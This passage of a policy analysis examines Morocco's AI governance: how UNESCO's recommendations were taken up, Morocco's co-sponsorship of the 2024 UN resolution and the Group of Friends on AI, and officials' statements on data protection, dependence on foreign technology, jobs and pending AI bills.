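The consultations produced four priorities: education, the use of AI in key industries, health care, and public services. UNESCO called the legal, institutional and training measures a "condition suspensive" for these priorities, using the French legal term for a condition that must be met first. It then made 17 recommendations in four groups.

| Recommendations | Main proposals | Related steps since the assessment |
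|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4: rules | Update laws, test AI under supervision, create liability rules | Agreement on a responsible AI platform |
| 5 to 8: institutions and data | Tie AI to the digital strategy, build shared datasets, support local languages, cooperate abroad | AI in Digital Morocco 2030, plans for a National Data Factory, Darija tools, work at the UN |
| 9 to 12: skills | Train specialists and teachers, fund research, retrain workers, form partnerships with companies | Jazari Institutes, joint laboratory with Mistral |
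| 13 to 17: inclusion and well-being | Use AI for equality, health, culture, farming and energy, and limit its environmental costs | Plan for a data centre on renewable energy |

Morocco's actions match UNESCO's recommendations most clearly on language. UNESCO recommended research on language technology for local languages, and the ministry and Mistral released their Darija tools two years later. UNESCO's advice to tie AI to the digital strategy was also easy to follow, since the government was already writing that strategy.

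The ministry signed an agreement with the CNDP, Morocco's data protection commission, to develop a responsible AI platform. Middle East AI News' *Morocco to develop responsible national AI platform* reports that the platform's framework will follow UNESCO's ethics principles and give AI developers and users clear guidelines. This is the most direct sign of UNESCO's influence on policy. Guidelines cannot give an injured person a new right to compensation, however, which would take a change in the law.

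Education has moved more slowly. On 14 April 2026 the national education council (CSEFRS) adopted *Pour l’adoption d’un cadre national d’orientation relatif à l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), which calls for a national framework on the use of AI in education, training and research. Schools and universities therefore still had no common guidance nearly two years after UNESCO's report. The proposals on health, culture and the environment seem to have led to even less action.

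TechAfrica News' *Morocco Rises 14 Spots in AI Readiness Index, Launches National AI Institutes* (2026) reports Morocco's higher ranking and the launch of the Jazari Institutes. In Assahifa's *Morocco Climbs 14 Spots in 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, Minister Says*, El Fallah Seghrouchni attributes the rise to international partnerships and national AI initiatives, including work on the legal framework. The 14 places are presumably a gain on the previous year's edition, so subtracting them from the 2023 rank of 88th would not reliably give the new rank. Such an index measures a government's preparations, so a country can rise in it by publishing plans.

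It is unclear how many of these steps the government took because of UNESCO. Morocco would probably have wanted data centres, AI graduates and foreign partners anyway. UNESCO's influence is more plausible where its advice was specific, as with the ethics principles behind the CNDP agreement.

### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

Moroccan accounts of the UN resolution describe a larger role for the country than the UN's own documents do. The 11 March draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists 55 sponsors in alphabetical order. They include Morocco and nine other African countries, among them Kenya and South Africa.

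Three days later the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, presented the draft to the press on behalf of the United States and 54 co-sponsors, including Morocco, according to the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The North Africa Post's *US, Moroccan ambassadors to UN present to media first-ever UN resolution* adds that only she and Hilale spoke. It describes Morocco as the "main co-sponsor", though the draft does not rank its sponsors. Africanews' *Countries submit draft resolution on AI use to UN General Assembly* (2024) also reports remarks by Hilale, so he clearly had a prominent place at the event.

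The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March. Thomas-Greenfield introduced it and said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The UN's summary of the meeting does not mention Morocco.

Hilale has since said that Morocco was the only Arab and African country the United States invited to present the resolution jointly. This fits the public events, though it would be wrong as a claim about sponsorship. UN Web TV's *Joint stakeout by US, Bahamas, Japan, Netherlands, Morocco, Singapore and UK* shows representatives of six countries joining Thomas-Greenfield at a press appearance, and Morocco was the only African or Arab country among them.

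He also said Morocco was honoured to be associated with the negotiation, according to The North Africa Post's *Washington-Rabat co-sponsored UN Resolution on AI*. It is unclear how much Morocco contributed to the wording. The evidence supports calling Morocco a sponsor that Washington chose as a public partner, but not a joint author.

The resolution covers only civilian AI. In its strongest passage, the Assembly calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that "pose undue risks" to human rights. It also encourages them to test systems before release, let users and outsiders report faults and misuse, label AI-generated content where possible, and offer people human review of automated decisions or another remedy. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one sets no deadlines and creates no body to check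 compliance.

Much of the text is about development, which helps explain its appeal to Morocco. The Assembly calls for money, training and technology for developing countries. The technology is to be shared on "mutually agreed terms", so no company or state has to hand it over. The Assembly also wants AI developers to take account of many languages in their training data, which would help speakers of Darija and Amazigh. The preamble takes note of UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness method, which Morocco was then among the first countries to use.

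### From the resolution to the group of friends

Three months later, Morocco and the United States set up the Group of Friends on Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development. A group of friends at the UN is an informal group of states that share an interest. It can hold meetings and prepare common positions, but it cannot adopt UN decisions.

Hilale and Thomas-Greenfield opened the group's first meeting at the US mission in New York on 21 June 2024, according to Jihane Rahhou's *Morocco, US Launch 'Friends of AI for Sustainable Development' Group at UN* (2024). Morocco's role in the group is much clearer than its role in the resolution. The Embassy of Morocco in the United States' *Morocco and the U.S. Launch a Group of Friends on Artificial Intelligence* describes the group as a joint initiative with the United States. By December 2024 the group had more than 70 member states, according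 to Assahifa's *Blinken Commends Partnership with Morocco in Artificial Intelligence*, which also reports the US secretary of state's praise for the partnership.

The group has paid particular attention to Africa. In July 2024 it held an event at UN headquarters on AI and African development, partly to give the continent a say in the global debate, according to The North Africa Post's *AI & sustainable development in Africa*. MAP reports that the American and Moroccan deputy ambassadors took part in another session, on the African Union's AI strategy. Such meetings let African officials put their case to other governments, though no African country appears to have gained funding or computing power directly from them.

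Morocco has also used the group to prepare for two newer UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess the evidence on the technology, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments to discuss how to manage it. In July 2025 Hilale said Morocco was helping to negotiate the terms for both. In June 2026 he co-chaired a meeting of the group. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who co-chair the Global Dialogue, briefed members on its first session, planned for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The North Africa Post's *Morocco’s Hilale Co-Chairs UN High-Level Meeting on AI* reports that officials from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, also took part.

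Hilale's main demand at that meeting was wider participation. He warned that 118 countries were absent from the international forums shaping the rules for AI, according to iAfrica's *Morocco’s UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance*. This is a strong argument for working through the UN, where every member state has a seat. But a country also needs specialists who can argue over technical rules, so Morocco's call for training complements its call for access.

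### What Morocco hopes to gain

Hilale gave his fullest explanation at the National AI Conference in Salé in July 2025. He said Morocco had chosen to work with Washington while also joining a Chinese initiative, and wanted to cooperate with all the leading countries without taking political sides. He also presented access to AI tools, skills and infrastructure as a matter of justice and digital sovereignty, not just technical assistance. Assahifa's report on the speech, *Morocco Positions Itself as Global Bridge-Builder in AI Governance, Says Omar Hilale*, does not identify the Chinese initiative.

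This position makes sense for a country that builds few advanced AI systems and has to buy or borrow much of the technology. Good relations with both the United States and China give Morocco more possible suppliers and investors, and may also make it useful to other governments. Hilale said Central Asian countries had asked Morocco to help draft and negotiate a UN resolution on AI in their region. But the position depends on both powers accepting it, and would become much harder to hold if either made access to its chips or models conditional on loyalty.

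Hilale also spoke openly about Morocco's ambition to lead in Africa. He said the country's work on AI could strengthen its case for hosting the international AI summit in 2027, after those in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The digital ministry has similar aims. It set up a digital hub with UNDP, the UN's development agency, which presents the hub as a sign of Morocco's leadership in cooperation among developing countries.

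Mezzour's reasons were more commercial. When UNESCO presented its assessment in 2024, she said its experts' help mattered while Morocco was supporting start-ups and research and trying to attract specialised foreign companies. She wanted the country to become a "major producer" in AI. UNESCO's approval could help attract investors, although companies choosing where to put a laboratory will probably care more about engineers, electricity and taxes.

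BTI's *Country Report 2026*, part of a German foundation's survey of political and economic change, is more critical of Moroccan diplomacy in general. It argues that the government has used football and the Western Sahara question as tools of soft power, and that this has drawn attention away from political and social problems at home. The report does not apply this argument to AI. The argument fits the speeches about leadership and summits fairly well, but it fits the work with UNESCO less well, because that work included an assessment that publicly listed Morocco's weaknesses.

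Morocco's diplomacy in New York has had less visible effect on its policy than its work with UNESCO. Digital Morocco 2030 came six months after the resolution and both emphasize skills and access, but the government was already preparing the strategy when the Assembly voted. In his speech in Salé, Hilale mostly described domestic policy as helping Morocco's diplomacy. He cited the strategy and its 11 billion dirhams as support for Morocco's role at the UN, and expected technological progress at home to strengthen the country's leadership in Africa.

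## What officials say about AI risks, and the rules they propose

Moroccan ministers describe AI mainly as an opportunity. The risk they name most often is dependence on foreign technology, followed by misuse of personal data and job losses. They say much less about biased systems or disinformation. The government has drafted or promised several laws in response, but none appears to have passed by late November 2026.

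### Dependence on foreign technology

El Fallah Seghrouchni argued for digital sovereignty at a product launch in Rabat, apparently in late 2025. The African news agency APA quotes her as saying that digital transformation is impossible without "national control over technology and data management". She called for a sovereign cloud and said that sovereignty depended as much on trust and moral responsibility as on technology.

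It was an odd occasion for that argument, because the product, a generative AI service for companies, came from Orange Morocco, part of a French telecoms group. Around the same time, she spoke about sovereignty in Casablanca at an event held by Dell, the American computer maker. She seems to have meant control over where data are stored and whose law applies to them, rather than an end to buying from foreign suppliers.

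The new government has taken the same position. Rahhou told the lower house on 16 November 2026 that Morocco should help develop AI and not only consume it, Alyaoum24 reports. Guellaa, his minister delegate, said the same month that the country should gradually become able to design its own AI systems and eventually export them.

The government discusses the dangers more openly in its draft budget law for 2027, which lists technological dependence, cyberthreats, the digital divide, and energy and water use, according to allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026). The usual remedy for dependence is to build data centres at home, which increases energy and water use. A data centre in Dakhla would free Moroccan users from foreign hosts, but it would need power and cooling in a dry region.

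### Personal data, bias and false content

Omar Seghrouchni, president of the data protection commission (CNDP) and not to be confused with the former minister, has spoken about personal data more persistently than any other official. On 19 June 2026, at Rally IA Future Lab, an AI innovation event in the desert town of Merzouga, he said that AI cannot succeed without data protection, according to Yao (2026), in *Omar Seghrouchni (CNDP) : «Pas de succès pour l’IA sans protection des données»*. This is doubtful as a general claim, since developers abroad have built very successful models on text and pictures they collected from the internet without asking anyone. It is more convincing for public services, which work badly if people are afraid to give accurate information.

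In August, before the September election, the commission reminded political parties of the rules on personal data. The subjects included AI and canvassing, according to Le Matin's *Élections 2026 : données personnelles, IA, prospection… la CNDP fixe les règles* (2026).

Rahhou worries more about people using AI without any guidance. On 10 November, he told a committee of the lower house during his budget presentation that banning AI tools would be the most dangerous option because people would keep using them anyway. According to the news site Hespress, he compared AI outside any official framework to the informal economy. A week later he told Hespress that a future law would forbid using someone's voice or image without consent, and that nobody should be able to put public health data into an AI system at will.

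On bias and opacity, El Fallah Seghrouchni called at the Orange launch for an ethical and transparent framework for AI, which her ministry would develop with the CNDP. At the Dell event she said the coming roadmap would include ways to assess ethical risks, in line with UNESCO's guidelines and the European Union's AI Act, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Fast-Tracks National AI Strategy With New Regulations*. Neither account explains what transparency would require. It could mean telling people that they are talking to a machine, giving them reasons for a decision, or letting auditors inspect the system. One line of text in a chatbot is enough for the first, but even the chatbot's developer may find the other two difficult.

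Officials hardly mention disinformation. Rahhou's rule on voices and images would cover a fake recording of a real politician, but not a false news story or a picture of a person who does not exist. In the statements reviewed, officials do not discuss advanced AI escaping human control or enabling mass harm.

### The CESE's opinion of 2024

The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a constitutional advisory body, had covered more of these risks before El Fallah Seghrouchni took office. It took up the subject on its own initiative and unanimously adopted *Quels usages et quelles perspectives de développement de l’intelligence artificielle au Maroc ?* (2024) on 27 June. Its commission on the knowledge society held hearings with companies and institutions, ran an online consultation and organised a workshop with the CGEM, the main employers' confederation. Researchers from an engineering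 school in Rabat contributed work on AI in farming.

About 72% of participants in the consultation called themselves moderately or very well informed about AI, whereas in a survey by the telecoms regulator that CESE also cites, only about a third of Moroccans had heard of it. So the finding that 85% of participants thought AI promising is weak evidence of what Moroccans in general think.

The council has described bias more specifically than the ministers have. A facial recognition system trained mainly on white faces may fail on others. Developers can also introduce bias when they choose how a system weighs competing goals, and users can introduce it through what they type into a chatbot that keeps learning. Culture is a related concern, because English made up 93% of the training text for GPT-3, an early language model.

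CESE identified a problem with applying a central rule of data protection law to AI. The law requires an organisation to collect personal data for a stated purpose and use them only for that purpose. A trained AI model can serve many purposes that nobody had in mind when the data were collected, which makes it hard to apply the rule and even harder to check compliance.

The council also warned that people could stop making decisions themselves. They may trust a system because it performs well, or defer to it because they cannot see how it reached its answer. Over time they lose the skill to do the work, and a system meant to assist them makes the decisions instead. The council calls this "algorithmic subordination". It was most worried about health and security. It also mentioned disinformation, cyberattacks, the power of large foreign companies and some experts' 2023 call for a temporary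 halt to AI development.

The paper described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all mental work, as a distant goal, citing an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article. That was weak evidence even in 2024, and progress in AI since then has made it weaker.

Although CESE lists many dangers, its recommendations are mostly about growth. Of the eight in its summary, only the revision of the data protection law is mainly a safeguard. The others include opening public data, tax breaks, a public-private investment fund, AI training throughout the education system, and a language model for Darija. The council also advised the state to concentrate on two or three sectors, such as education, health and farming. Successive governments have followed the advice on Darija, but their plans still cover many more than three sectors.

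### Rahhou's argument about jobs

Rahhou told the lower house on 16 November that AI would create new occupations and make existing ones more productive. He saw the challenge as turning the possible risks into opportunities to create and strengthen jobs. He said the government would identify the occupations that AI affects most, work out which skills they will need, and prepare continuing training and retraining.

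Higher productivity could protect jobs, but only if demand grows with it. If AI lets a call centre agent handle twice as many calls, the company can keep all its staff only if clients send it twice as much work. Clients could instead use the same AI to answer the calls themselves.

The limited Moroccan evidence is about customer service. The outsourcing company Intelcia told CESE in March 2024 that chatbots and voice assistants could profoundly change a sector with tens of thousands of Moroccan workers. At the time, companies saw AI more as a tool to help their agents than as a replacement for them. Voice systems have improved a good deal since, so the government can hardly rely on that view now.

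Nearly 1.5 million Moroccan jobs could change profoundly by 2030, according to Le360's *L’intelligence artificielle au cœur de la refonte du marché du travail*, which draws on a debate among executives and experts in Casablanca. AI Made in Morocco aims for 50,000 AI-related jobs by the same year, or one for every 30 jobs that could change. Retraining for AI jobs could therefore absorb only a small share of the people affected, and most would have to stay in their occupations and learn to do them differently. The council thought this likely, because AI tends to take over particular tasks rather than whole occupations.

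Even that would need very large-scale training. Morocco aims to train 100,000 people a year in digital skills. At that rate, reaching 1.5 million people would take 15 years, even if every place went to someone whose job was changing rather than to a student. The comparison is rough, because many workers may need only a few days of instruction. However, the programmes Rahhou described were still being planned.

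Morocco may have some time. At a forum in Rabat on 14 July 2026, the higher education minister, the head of the CGEM, company executives and academics heard that AI had not yet affected youth employment in Morocco, although it was changing the tasks of new recruits. Médias24's *L’IA n’a pas encore bouleversé le marché du travail marocain*, a sponsored article, contrasts this with countries where companies have gone furthest in adopting AI. If slow adoption explains the difference, the government is shortening its own preparation time by urging companies to adopt AI faster. (Mezzour, who now runs a consultancy called DecisiveAI, made a separate point that month, warning against blaming AI for every current wave of layoffs.)

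CESE cites an International Labour Organization estimate that AI could eliminate 5.5% of jobs in developed countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. Morocco belongs to neither group, so a study of Moroccan occupations would be more useful. Rahhou promised one but did not name any occupations it would cover.

### What the law already covers

Morocco's main protection against the misuse of AI is Law 09-08, the 2009 data protection law, which the CNDP enforces. It requires organisations to handle personal data fairly and for specified purposes, whether an employer puts staff files into a chatbot or a spreadsheet. UNESCO's assessment had already identified a gap in how the law covers personal facts that AI infers. The law also offers little protection when the harm does not come from personal data, such as when a system gives dangerous advice or a company replaces its staff with AI.

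The government issued Decree 2-24-921, which addresses dependence on foreign technology, on 22 October 2024, the day before El Fallah Seghrouchni replaced Mezzour. The decree regulates how organisations of vital importance, those whose failure would endanger the country's security, economy or public health, may use cloud providers. APA presents it as the legal side of the effort to keep critical data under national jurisdiction. It does not govern the quality or fairness of AI systems that run on cloud services, nor does it cover ordinary companies and citizens who use a foreign chatbot.

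### Bills in preparation

Several texts would fill some of these gaps.

| Text | Who prepared it | Subject | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to Law 09-08 | CNDP and Justice Ministry | Personal data in AI, blockchain and precision medicine | Government's General Secretariat, November 2026 |
| Digital X.0 | Digital ministry and other national institutions | Digital resilience, with security and privacy by design | Struggling, July 2026 |
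| Digital administration bill | Digital ministry | Online government, including its use of AI | In preparation, June 2026 |
| National AI agency bill | Members of parliament | A national agency for AI | Proposed, June 2026 |
| Law on AI uses | Rahhou's ministry | Forbidden, controlled and free uses | Under discussion, November 2026 |

The data protection amendments are the furthest along. An official source told Hespress that the General Secretariat, which checks the legal drafting of bills before ministers discuss them, has received the text and is reviewing it with the CNDP. Omar Seghrouchni said in July that the changes would keep the law's basic principles and add rules for new kinds of processing. El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era*, points out that the full text and the timetable are not public. It is therefore impossible to tell whether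 the amendments cover inferred data or models used beyond their original purpose. CESE had asked for a revision 29 months earlier.

El Fallah Seghrouchni said in Rabat in July 2026 that the Digital X.0 bill was struggling because it "bothers many people", and that she was fighting for it, according to Le360's *Souveraineté numérique*, a summary of a report in *Les Inspirations Eco*. She did not say whom it bothered. Public accounts of the bill include the principles of security and privacy by design, which mean that an organisation has to plan for both before it builds a system, but they give no specific duties or penalties.

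At the Dell event months earlier, she had described a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for AI and digital technology as complete. Her ministry had worked on it with the national police, the information security directorate, the CNDP and the Digital Development Agency. If this framework was Digital X.0, she can only have meant that a draft existed. The police are also likely to use AI, for facial recognition among other things, and it is unclear whether the text would limit what they can do.

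In June she told a member of parliament in a written answer that her ministry was preparing a law on digital administration, with provisions on the use of AI, Ahdath.info reports. This law may be Digital X.0 or part of it, since both come from her ministry and deal with privacy and security. It is unclear what has happened to either since the election.

In *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l'IA* that month, Hanae Belkheir also explained a members' bill for a national AI agency, which is the subject of Chaker (2026). The bill revived an idea the opposition had put forward in the upper house in 2024. Now that Morocco has a ministry of AI, the bill's supporters will have to explain what an agency would add, and the best answer would be independence from the minister.

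### A law for users, not for AI companies

Rahhou proposes a law that would forbid some uses of AI, require a licence, a declaration or monitoring for others, and leave the rest free. The law is meant to give courts a basis for deciding whether someone has done wrong, not to judge the technology itself. As an example of what other countries forbid, he mentioned social scoring, in which a state deducts points from citizens for offences and may then stop them from travelling. He said Morocco would probably not adopt social scoring, which falls short of a promise to ban it.

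The law would put no obligations on the global companies that supply AI. Rahhou told Hespress that these companies only provide a service, and that countries with AI laws, including those of the European Union, have likewise regulated how AI is used. He is wrong about the EU, whose AI Act sorts uses by risk but also places duties on developers, including the makers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine them.

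There is a practical case for his choice. Morocco is a small market, so a company facing costly local duties might ignore them or withdraw its product. Moroccan courts can also reach a Moroccan fraudster far more easily than an AI developer in California. But users cannot correct a biased model or find out which personal data went into it. Rahhou said companies could train their systems to refuse access to data without permission. Leaving this protection to the companies' goodwill would be a large concession for a government so concerned about dependence on foreign technology.

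### Legislating now or waiting

Supporters of early legislation argue that practice is already ahead of the law. In a July 2026 column, *Le Maroc de la citoyenneté numérique a besoin d'une nouvelle génération*, Jraifi asks whether the legal framework is keeping pace with the technology and calls for a new generation of laws. Rahhou's warning about unguided use is consistent with this view. CESE adds that Morocco's international commitments on AI ethics are hard to carry out without specific rules and institutions to apply them.

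Businesses are the main advocates of caution in regulating AI, and their fear of rigid rules came up in UNESCO's consultation. CESE shares part of this concern and warns data protection authorities against rules that would hold back innovation. It also observes that many countries begin with voluntary guidelines, which let a government learn about the problems before it legislates.

The two sides disagree more about some rules than others. Fake recordings and leaks of health data are familiar harms, and a ban on them would not go out of date with the next model, so waiting would achieve little. There is more reason to wait on licences, because officials would have to decide which uses need one while the technology and its uses keep changing. A poor list could burden a small Moroccan company and miss the more dangerous uses. Rahhou could therefore move ahead with the data protection amendments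 and the rule on voices and images while his ministry tests the licensing system through guidelines. He has not said in what order he will proceed.
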